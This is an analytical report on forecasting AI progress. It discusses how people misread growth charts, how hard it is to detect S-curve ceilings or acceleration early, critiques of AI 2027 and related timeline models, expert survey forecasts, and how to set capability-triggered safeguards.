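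Another option is to measure progress in "years at the old rate". If AI made research ten times as fast, each calendar year would count as ten. This unit lets a planner combine measures as different as Elo points and time horizons, and see how much less time there would be to prepare. But it hides how much progress the old rate produced. If a time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every three and a half, 21 months now count as 42. Progress in this unit doubles, but the time horizon rises 64-fold instead of eightfold. The unit also assumes that the old trend would have continued. If it would have levelled off after ten years, "20 years of progress at the old rate" has no clear meaning.

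### How people read growth charts

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave students a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index was growing exponentially and would reach about 22,000 by then. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people typically continue such a series at a constant percentage rate, but with an exponent usually less than a fifth of the true one. Continuing from 148 with a fifth of the true exponent gives only about 400. As the title suggests, showing people more of the series does not improve their predictions.

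In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) uses the experiment as a case study of flawed research. A weakness of the design is that five numbers are not enough to determine a curve. A smooth polynomial through the same five numbers reaches only about 4,350, so a low answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, avoided this problem by using numbers already known. In March 2020, they asked people to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line and understated the real growth by 45.7%.

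Experiments on whether a logarithmic axis helps seem to conflict. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths and asked them in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Half saw an ordinary axis and half a logarithmic one. According to the researchers' summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 84% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 41% with the logarithmic one.

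Participants also predicted what total deaths would be a week later. Their predictions averaged 63,429 with the ordinary axis and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, while the true figure was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident.

Part of the gap may come from how the charts were drawn. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) objects that the logarithmic axis started at 0.1 deaths. One reader of the summary noted that this axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, while the linear axis had one every 10,000.

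The evidence that the scale changed people's policy preferences is weaker. In a plain comparison, the groups did not differ significantly in their views on closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks or a tax to pay for masks. Differences appeared only after Romano and colleagues adjusted for other answers, including answers about the chart that the scale had affected. A Canadian study they cite found that the scale had no effect.

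Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that a logarithmic axis can help people predict exponential growth. They explained both scales to 122 volunteers, showed them 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Estimates made with a logarithmic axis were close to correct when cases grew by an average of 31% a day, while those made with an ordinary axis were too low. At the fastest growth rates, the logarithmic axis had a clear advantage only over ordinary charts whose vertical axis extended far above the data.

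A study at Vilnius University, *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), helps explain the conflict. The researchers showed 95 students made-up case numbers for three countries and tested whether they could read the chart and make predictions from it.

| Task | Correct with ordinary axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
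| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Readers judged amounts better on an ordinary axis and the direction of a trend better on a logarithmic one. A typical mistake on the logarithmic axis was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. Computer science students did no better at first than language students. After a two-slide lesson, the share who read the value correctly on the logarithmic chart rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students.

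Irregular data make the task harder. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered.

The wording next to a chart can matter as much as its axis. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) described the same epidemic to some people as growing by 26% a day and to others as doubling every three days. The correct forecast was about a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Giving the doubling time reduced the error, but 67% of the second group still gave biased answers, compared with 90% of the first.

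### Rules for trend charts

- To forecast a date, put calendar time on an ordinary horizontal axis.
- Use a logarithmic vertical axis to compare growth rates. Label values between the powers of ten, and write the doubling time beside the line.
- Add a second chart with an ordinary vertical axis if the actual amounts matter.
- If someone points to a turning point, move the end of the chart and any reference year, and check whether the turning point stays on the same date.
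- If a score has a maximum, also plot the odds of success or the failure rate before concluding that progress has slowed.
- If someone claims that growth is superexponential or will reach infinity, find out which measure they used and what an infinite value would mean in practice.
- Before extending a straight line, find out what has kept the trend going and whether it can last as long as the forecast.

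## Can observers tell which curve they are on in time to act?

Observers can usually measure the current growth rate, but they cannot reliably estimate the ceiling of an S-curve until growth is a third to a half of the way there, because the ceiling barely slows growth at first. They can detect acceleration early if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few large ones, most of the acceleration may be over before they can be sure of it.

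### A ceiling barely shows at first

The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves whose ceilings are 10,000 and 1,000. All three start at 1.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After five years, the lowest curve is 3% below the exponential. If each measurement could be off by 10%, the data would fit all three curves about equally well, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other and the exponential has none.

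To detect the slowdown when the quantity has reached 3% of its ceiling, an observer would have to notice that the doubling time had risen from 12 months to 12.4. The slowdown is obvious at half the ceiling, but by then the quantity can double at most once more.

### How far off early fits are

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports a study with Alain Debecker that fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20%, with 90% confidence.

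Forecasters usually want an answer much earlier than that. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated forecasts made from only the first 5% of the rise. Each of the 10,000 simulated records had 50 data points with random errors. The table gives the estimated ceilings as percentages of the true ceiling.

| Fitting method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
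|---|---|---|
| Assumes the correct kind of random error | 40% | 20% to 55% |
| Assumes errors of the same absolute size at every level | 70% | 20% to 2,000% |

Both methods typically underestimated the ceiling until the data covered 30% to 40% of the rise. The first method's estimates of the growth rate were roughly right even when the data covered only 5% of the rise, so its forecasts did well at first. They fell below the true curve once the curve had reached about a fifth of its ceiling.

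Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes the same bias toward low ceilings after fitting 15,000 to 20,000 curves to real data. He compensates by fitting each curve several times and keeping the highest plausible ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data closely but predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the curve's midpoint.

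Wagenvoort tried two remedies. First, he simulated curves with known ceilings, measured how far the estimates fell short, and scaled up the real estimate to match. In simulations this removed most of the bias, but it requires knowing what kind of random error the data contain. Second, he used the growth of 120 earlier technologies as a guide to what is plausible. That method puts the world's solar electricity in 2050 at about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000, a 36-fold spread.

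*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a review of research on how new products spread, concludes that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are difficult to beat. That makes them a sensible benchmark, but they can still be inaccurate.

### Plateaus announced too soon

Solar power is the best-known case. In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a baseline scenario in which the capacity added each year fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 150 gigawatts in 2021, and by 2022 the IEA expected annual additions of 650 gigawatts in 2030 (pv magazine, 2022).

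*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated the error. Each year it raised its starting point to the latest figure, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Yearly installations stop rising at the midpoint of a logistic curve, so each new projection in effect placed the midpoint in the present.

The IEA's baseline assumed only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it was not strictly a forecast. But commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The IEA's forecast of all renewable capacity added between 2022 and 2026 rose by 76% in two years, from 1,092 gigawatts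 to about 1,920, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Part of the rise came from policies that governments adopted during the energy crisis, which no curve fitted to earlier data could have included.

The same agency did much better on total energy demand. A study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate. One likely reason is that mistakes about growth rates matter less when growth is slow. A forecaster who assumes half the true growth rate for ten years will end up 9% too low for something that grows by 2% a year, and 68% too low for something that doubles every three years.

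*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the example of the United Nations' birth rate projections. The UN repeatedly projected that steady declines in countries' birth rates were about to slow, but the declines continued. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023 before rising to 0.75 in 2024. The decline stopped, at least for a time, but well below the level that had seemed like its natural end. Alexander puts the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons first in his list of false plateaus.

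He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Forecasters can also extend trends too far, as with von Foerster's population formula and the early growth in jet speeds. Forecasts based on S-curves can overshoot as well. One logistic model of how energy sources replace each other predicted that oil's share of British energy would fall to nearly zero by 2000, but Wagenvoort notes that it is still almost 30%.

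### Will a trend last as long again?

Alexander's rule for trends that nobody understands, which gives them an even chance of lasting as long again as they already have, is known as Lindy's law. More generally, a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of lasting at least x more:

a / (a + x)

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If that time is ten minutes, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it is 100,000 years, the chance is almost zero.

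For AI, the rule gave the 78% chance of at least two more years mentioned earlier, but it is very imprecise. After seven years of rapid scaling, its 95% range for the time remaining runs from about two months to 273 years. The answer also depends on which trend we choose. If we date the current trend from the arrival of reasoning models, it was about a year and a half old in mid-2026, and the rule gives only a 43% chance of two more years.

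A deeper objection is that the rule assumes a process becomes less likely to end as it gets older. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending within a year, and a 70-year-old trend has a 1.4% chance. That may suit a process with no natural lifespan, but it fails for people, since an 80-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 160. AI scaling, like a person, may become more likely to end as it gets older, because each further year takes a larger share of the world's money, chips and electricity.

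Alexander reports that forecasters who study such inputs expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. He uses Lindy's law mainly to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that AI will level off below some dangerous level. They should either explain what will stop it or say why the default does not apply. The law does not help predict acceleration, because it concerns only how long the present trend will last.

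### How many improvements reveal an acceleration?

A few short doublings in a row may be the start of an explosion or just luck. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell, using a model in which improvements arrive at random and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement stays constant under steady exponential growth, but under acceleration it falls to 76% of its previous length each time capability doubles.

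Waits vary so much that observers can learn little from a few of them. Even if the average stays the same, 39% of waits are less than half the average.

The calculation assumes an ideal observer who sees each improvement as it happens, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how quickly the waits between improvements would shrink under acceleration. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides which process is at work, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table shows how many improvements that takes if capability at first grows at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. "Time left" is the average time until the accelerating formula reaches infinity.

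| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time they take | Time left | Total rise in capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17-fold |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512-fold |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 100,000-fold |

Larger improvements require fewer observations, but each observation takes up much more of the available time. With 1% improvements, an observer can decide with 60% of the expected time left, while tenfold improvements leave little more than a week.

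Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate a model and are not forecasts of AI development. They depend on the assumptions that AI already does all the research, that r is 1.39 and that nothing delays the use of an improvement. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the model's "improvements" do not correspond to anything researchers can count. Routine software tuning may resemble the top row, and a breakthrough such as reasoning models a lower one.

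Real observers would mostly do worse, because they see model releases and benchmark scores instead of every improvement, and they have to estimate the starting pace. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an unknown starting pace would raise the number of improvements needed by about 59%. An observer who tested again after each improvement would also need a stricter standard, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every acceleration, however slight.

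But the limit applies only to observers who rely on the timing of improvements. METR's staff also had interviews and internal data when they assessed Anthropic, and such evidence could reveal a feedback loop before its effect on the trend is clear.

### The date stays uncertain

An observer who had detected the acceleration would still not know when it would peak. In the version with doublings, the time left before the peak averages 4.2 times the current average wait, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 10 to 32 months at the start and about four to twelve weeks after nine doublings. It narrows greatly in calendar time, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end.

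Li and colleagues prove that this relative uncertainty never shrinks. After each improvement the process restarts as a faster copy of itself, and past waits don't help predict whether the next ones will be long or short. Smaller steps make the date more predictable, because long and short waits average out. With 1% improvements, the range at the start is only 15.5 to 17.9 months.

Those ranges assume that the observer knows r. In another illustration, Li and colleagues let r vary over a published range of about 0.7 to 2.1. There is then a 74% chance that r is above 1, the condition for an explosion. If an explosion does happen, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Better measurements could narrow the range for r, but they would not reduce the randomness of the waits.

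### What past data cannot settle

Ord's mathematics shows that a singularity depends on the whole curve, so no finite stretch of data can prove that growth is heading for one or rule it out. Growth could still turn hyperbolic after a century of being exponential, or become exponential after looking hyperbolic.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity after 19.0 months. If doublings instead stop getting shorter after the twentieth, the curve never reaches infinity, but no data from the first twenty doublings could distinguish it from the first curve. Both curves pass a millionfold increase after 18.9 months, so anyone preparing for that level would have the same amount of time on either.

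## How much does the shape of the curve change forecasts of transformative AI?

The shape of the curve barely changes the forecast date of a milestone a few doublings away, but it can move the date of a more distant one by a decade. A worked example with AI time horizons shows why.

### From two days' work to a thousand years'

This calculation assumes a time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could reliably measure in spring 2026, and a doubling time of four months, close to METR's estimate for models released since 2023. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long and would take about seven doublings to reach. A horizon of a thousand working years would take ten more.

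If the doubling time stays constant, n doublings take 4n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take:

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If each takes 10% longer, the total is 40 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months.

| Target | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 7 | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
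| 1,000 working years | 17 | 33 months | 68 months | 162 months |
| Tasks of any length | Infinitely many | 40 months | Never | Never |

Depending on the curve, forecasts that start from April 2026 have AI reaching a working year between January 2028 and June 2029, and a thousand working years between January 2029 and October 2039.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings finish within 40 months. The curve is a hyperbola with a singularity in August 2029, although its r in Ord's family of equations is about 1.15, only slightly above the value of 1 that gives an exponential.

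The shape of the curve also determines how much the choice of target matters. Raising the target a thousandfold adds 12 months if doubling times shorten, 40 months if they stay constant, and more than ten years if they lengthen.

### Why AI 2027 assumed shorter doublings

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. One of the methods behind its dates extended METR's time-horizon trend and allowed for doublings that get shorter. Kokotajlo thought it was reasonable for each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, and he and his colleague Eli Lifland calculated that this would lead to AGI in 2028.

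Kokotajlo had two reasons to expect the doubling time to shorten, apart from any help AI gives to AI research. First, he reasoned that AGI's time horizon must be infinite, because AGI could do every task that people can, however long. Second, he found it hard to imagine an AI system that reliably completed ten-year projects but needed two more years and four more doublings to manage 160-year ones.

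His other reason was that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones do not. A worker who can handle a one-day project needs to learn little more to handle a ten-day one, but going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many new skills. If AI systems learn skills at a steady rate, each doubling in the length of task they can handle should come sooner than the last.

The argument from infinity is the weaker of the two. METR times only the people who succeed at a task. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but most mathematicians who tried never succeeded. An AI system that could do half of all such seven-year tasks might therefore already outperform people, even though its time horizon would be finite. If AGI does require an infinite time horizon, it is harder to reach, and that by itself is no reason to expect it sooner. The argument from skills is more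 plausible, but it assumes that AI learns advanced skills as fast as basic ones, even though there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that a curve of this kind builds the conclusion into the forecast. If AI's time horizon in the worked example started at one minute instead of 16 hours, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would still reach a working year after 33 months, only a year later than before. With constant doubling times, the lower start would add more than three years. The forecast therefore barely responds to the current level of AI and depends mainly on the assumed shortening, for which there was little direct evidence. *The practical value of flawed models* also found the curve suspicious and, when trying out the forecasters' code, set the probability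 of superexponential growth to about zero.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had important limitations and a few errors. Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But the forecasters rejected most of the criticisms and argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also had not treated acceleration as certain, and one of them had given it a 45% chance.

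Later data show that the published curve predicted progress too early. A reader pointed out that it predicted a time horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as 3 hours 6 minutes. The AI Futures Project had called the curve a simplified version of its model. The miss also doesn't rule out acceleration, because a superexponential curve can start later or climb more slowly.

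### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier work with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of programming about three to five years later than the earlier work had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

In this model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Progress can accelerate because AI helps improve the software and because each doubling of the time horizon may require a smaller increase in effective compute than the last.

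METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the setting for the second kind of acceleration, one of 33, could alone move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One reader made the time horizon grow exponentially with effective compute and got a date of 2042. METR's alternative model has only eight settings.

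The AI Futures Project recognised the problem. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

u − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

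With so few doublings, the shape of the curve hardly matters. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 18 months, and if each took 10% more, it would be 25. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months.

The uncertainty is now about today's uplift from AI, which is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the typical estimate rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR trial found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought its method made those figures too low. If uplift were 1.04x, the wait would be about 44 months instead of 21.

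The forecasters also extended trends in time horizons and in AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

### The 2026 revisions

Forecast dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, and METR's report on Anthropic led to a larger change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

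| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Its earlier forecasts were less clear about this.

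The November change comes more from the measured pace of progress than from the shape of the curve. Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, without assuming any further acceleration, and got July or September 2027. The full model, which includes further acceleration, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 estimate. Part of that difference arises because those simulations usually start with better research taste, so acceleration accounts for at most about seven months.

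There are good reasons to be cautious about these dates. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic goes down to 1.3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Either the model's ranges were too narrow or the new estimate is too high. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

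### If computing power grows more slowly

Other forecasters, and the late end of the AI Futures Project's own range, allow for a slowdown as computing power becomes harder to expand.

Suppose growth in computing power and better software each contribute half of AI progress. If computing power then grows half as fast, overall progress slows by a quarter, and the four-month doubling time lengthens to 5.3 months. The seven doublings in the worked example take 37 months instead of 28. If computing power stops growing, they take 56 months, and probably longer, because researchers also need chips to test new software.

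A slowdown delays distant milestones most because nearer ones may arrive before it starts. If computing power starts to grow half as fast after 32 months, the first seven doublings are not delayed, but 17 doublings take 80 months instead of 68.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, used this reasoning to adjust a simple forecast. By their measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's final stage, from automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer because they thought growth in computing power and the number of human researchers would slow, though automated research would speed progress up. The AI Futures Project gives the same slowdown as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. If AI hasn't automated programming by the time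 growth in computing power slows, the remaining progress could take many more years.

### A forecast that lasted about a month

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have twice turned out too late, for reasons that had little to do with acceleration. In 2020, Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much computing AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when companies would be able to afford it. Its central date was in the 2050s. In 2023, Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation, which moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks even 2043 now looks late, and he notes that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from other parts of the calculation.

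Cotra's next forecast missed much sooner. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher to allow for the faster recent pace. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, but only four reliably.

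Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), written the month after the first forecast, raises Cotra's estimate of the time horizon at the end of the year to more than 100 hours. Growth from 12 hours at METR's 131-day doubling time would reach roughly 70 hours, so the new forecast assumes somewhat faster growth. METR's tasks are too short to test the new forecast.

Cotra also gave a new reason why the time horizon might soon grow superexponentially. A short task like debugging a program is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI systems could do 80-hour tasks reliably and divide up the work well, they might be able to complete projects of almost any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

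If Cotra is right about dividing up work, a sudden rise in the time horizon would partly reflect how people measure long tasks. A 1,000-hour project made of many 40-hour tasks needs good coordination, but not necessarily a system 25 times as capable as one that can do a 40-hour task. The longest time horizons in the worked example may therefore be a weaker measure of ability than they seem.

### 2027 or 2050?

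Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a date after 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Someone with the median expert's numbers would reach a 50% overall probability only in the late 2050s, because of the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

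People at AI companies have made much earlier forecasts. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", which it describes as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It used a stricter definition than Anthropic's and came out before METR's report on Anthropic. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking personally, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths or overthrow a government. Mother Jones calls such an early date an outlier.

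The milestones differ a great deal.

| Milestone | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI at the 90th percentile in all mainly non-physical jobs, at limited cost | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if it happens this century |
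| AI as important as agriculture, or more so | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 35% by 2040 |

AI can far surpass people in one field without meeting the broader definitions of transformative AI. Leading models are already superhuman at mathematics, as Mother Jones notes, but AI still falls short of good professionals in many other jobs.

The last row is closest to the rough definition of transformative AI. Experts thought that much impact by 2040 was more likely than AGI by 2039, whose probability works out at about 20% (a quarter of 80%). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but they fit the idea that AI could transform society before it can do every office job.

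### What accounts for the gap

The forecasts use different milestones, but that explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though the survey's AGI would be no more capable. The survey's conditions on cost, commercial release and agreement among the panel could add some delay, but they are unlikely to add more than a decade.

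The experts also expected a slower curve. Their median forecast for the time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April, which means doubling about every seven months. But they didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, or about five months with a four-month doubling time. Together the two forecasts imply a sharp slowdown, although they are medians of separate answers, so it's possible that no single expert held both views. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, so some answers were soon out of date.

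The worked example shows roughly how much each choice matters. The table starts from 28 months, the time it takes to reach a working year if the doubling time stays constant, and changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Time needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 21 months | 7 months less |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 38 months | 10 months more |
| Target of 1,000 working years | 68 months | 40 months more |
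| Time horizon in real work a third as long | 34 months | 6 months more |
| Time horizon in real work doubles every seven months | 49 months | 21 months more |

The choice of threshold matters more than the curve for the nearer target, but less for a target of a thousand working years. That target arrives almost 11 years later if doubling times lengthen instead of shorten. Because the two effects combine, nobody can assign a fixed share of the disagreement to each. A forecaster who chooses a demanding threshold and expects a slowdown will get a much later date than either assumption would give alone.

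The last two rows concern the step from benchmarks to real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies and about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check. If time horizons double every four months, AI would reach a given time horizon on easily checked software tasks almost two years before it did on typical company tasks.

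Redwood Research found no sign that the gap for company tasks was growing quickly. If it isn't, the gap delays any milestone by only four to six months. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the gap is widening. In that case, AI's ability to do real work would grow more slowly, and distant milestones would arrive years later. Forecasts of what AI can do at work also leave out economic bottlenecks that could delay its effect on society, such as construction, regulation and tasks that still need people.

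## What should planners do under each answer?

A plan is useful only if people can carry it out in time. Preparation time depends mostly on legislatures, building sites and training courses, which work at much the same speed whatever AI does. The time available depends on whether technological change keeps accelerating or settles into a stable regime. Planners can compare the time needed with the time available in each case, and work out what they would lose by preparing for the wrong one.

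### Steady growth: plan in doublings

Google DeepMind reports that its capability index has kept rising at a constant rate, which is recent evidence for steady exponential growth. This is the easiest kind of growth to plan for, because today's doubling time will still hold next year. But steady growth can still be much too fast for governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

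Suppose a law takes three years to come into force. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 35 times as long by then. If it doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as long. The law's start date is therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do by then.

Planners can instead attach duties to a measured level of capability and work backwards. If a safeguard must be ready when capability reaches level C, takes L months to prepare, and capability doubles every D months, work has to begin at this level:

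C × 2^(−L/D)

The table applies this to a safeguard that takes 12 months and must be ready when the time horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours. The last two rows allow for acceleration after the work begins.

| Doubling time | Time horizon at which work must begin |
|---|---|
| Seven months | 610 hours |
| Four months | 250 hours |
| Four months, then each 10% shorter | 190 hours |
| Four months, then each 24% shorter | 80 hours |

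A planner who expects steady four-month doublings and starts when AI reaches 250 hours will be about five weeks late if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each is 24% shorter, as Chan and colleagues' figures imply, the planner will be more than two and a half months late. Starting at a lower level guards against this delay and costs little. If growth levels off instead, AI may never reach the trigger, in which case the government spends nothing.

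The idea of tying duties to capability is several years old. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, whereas earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

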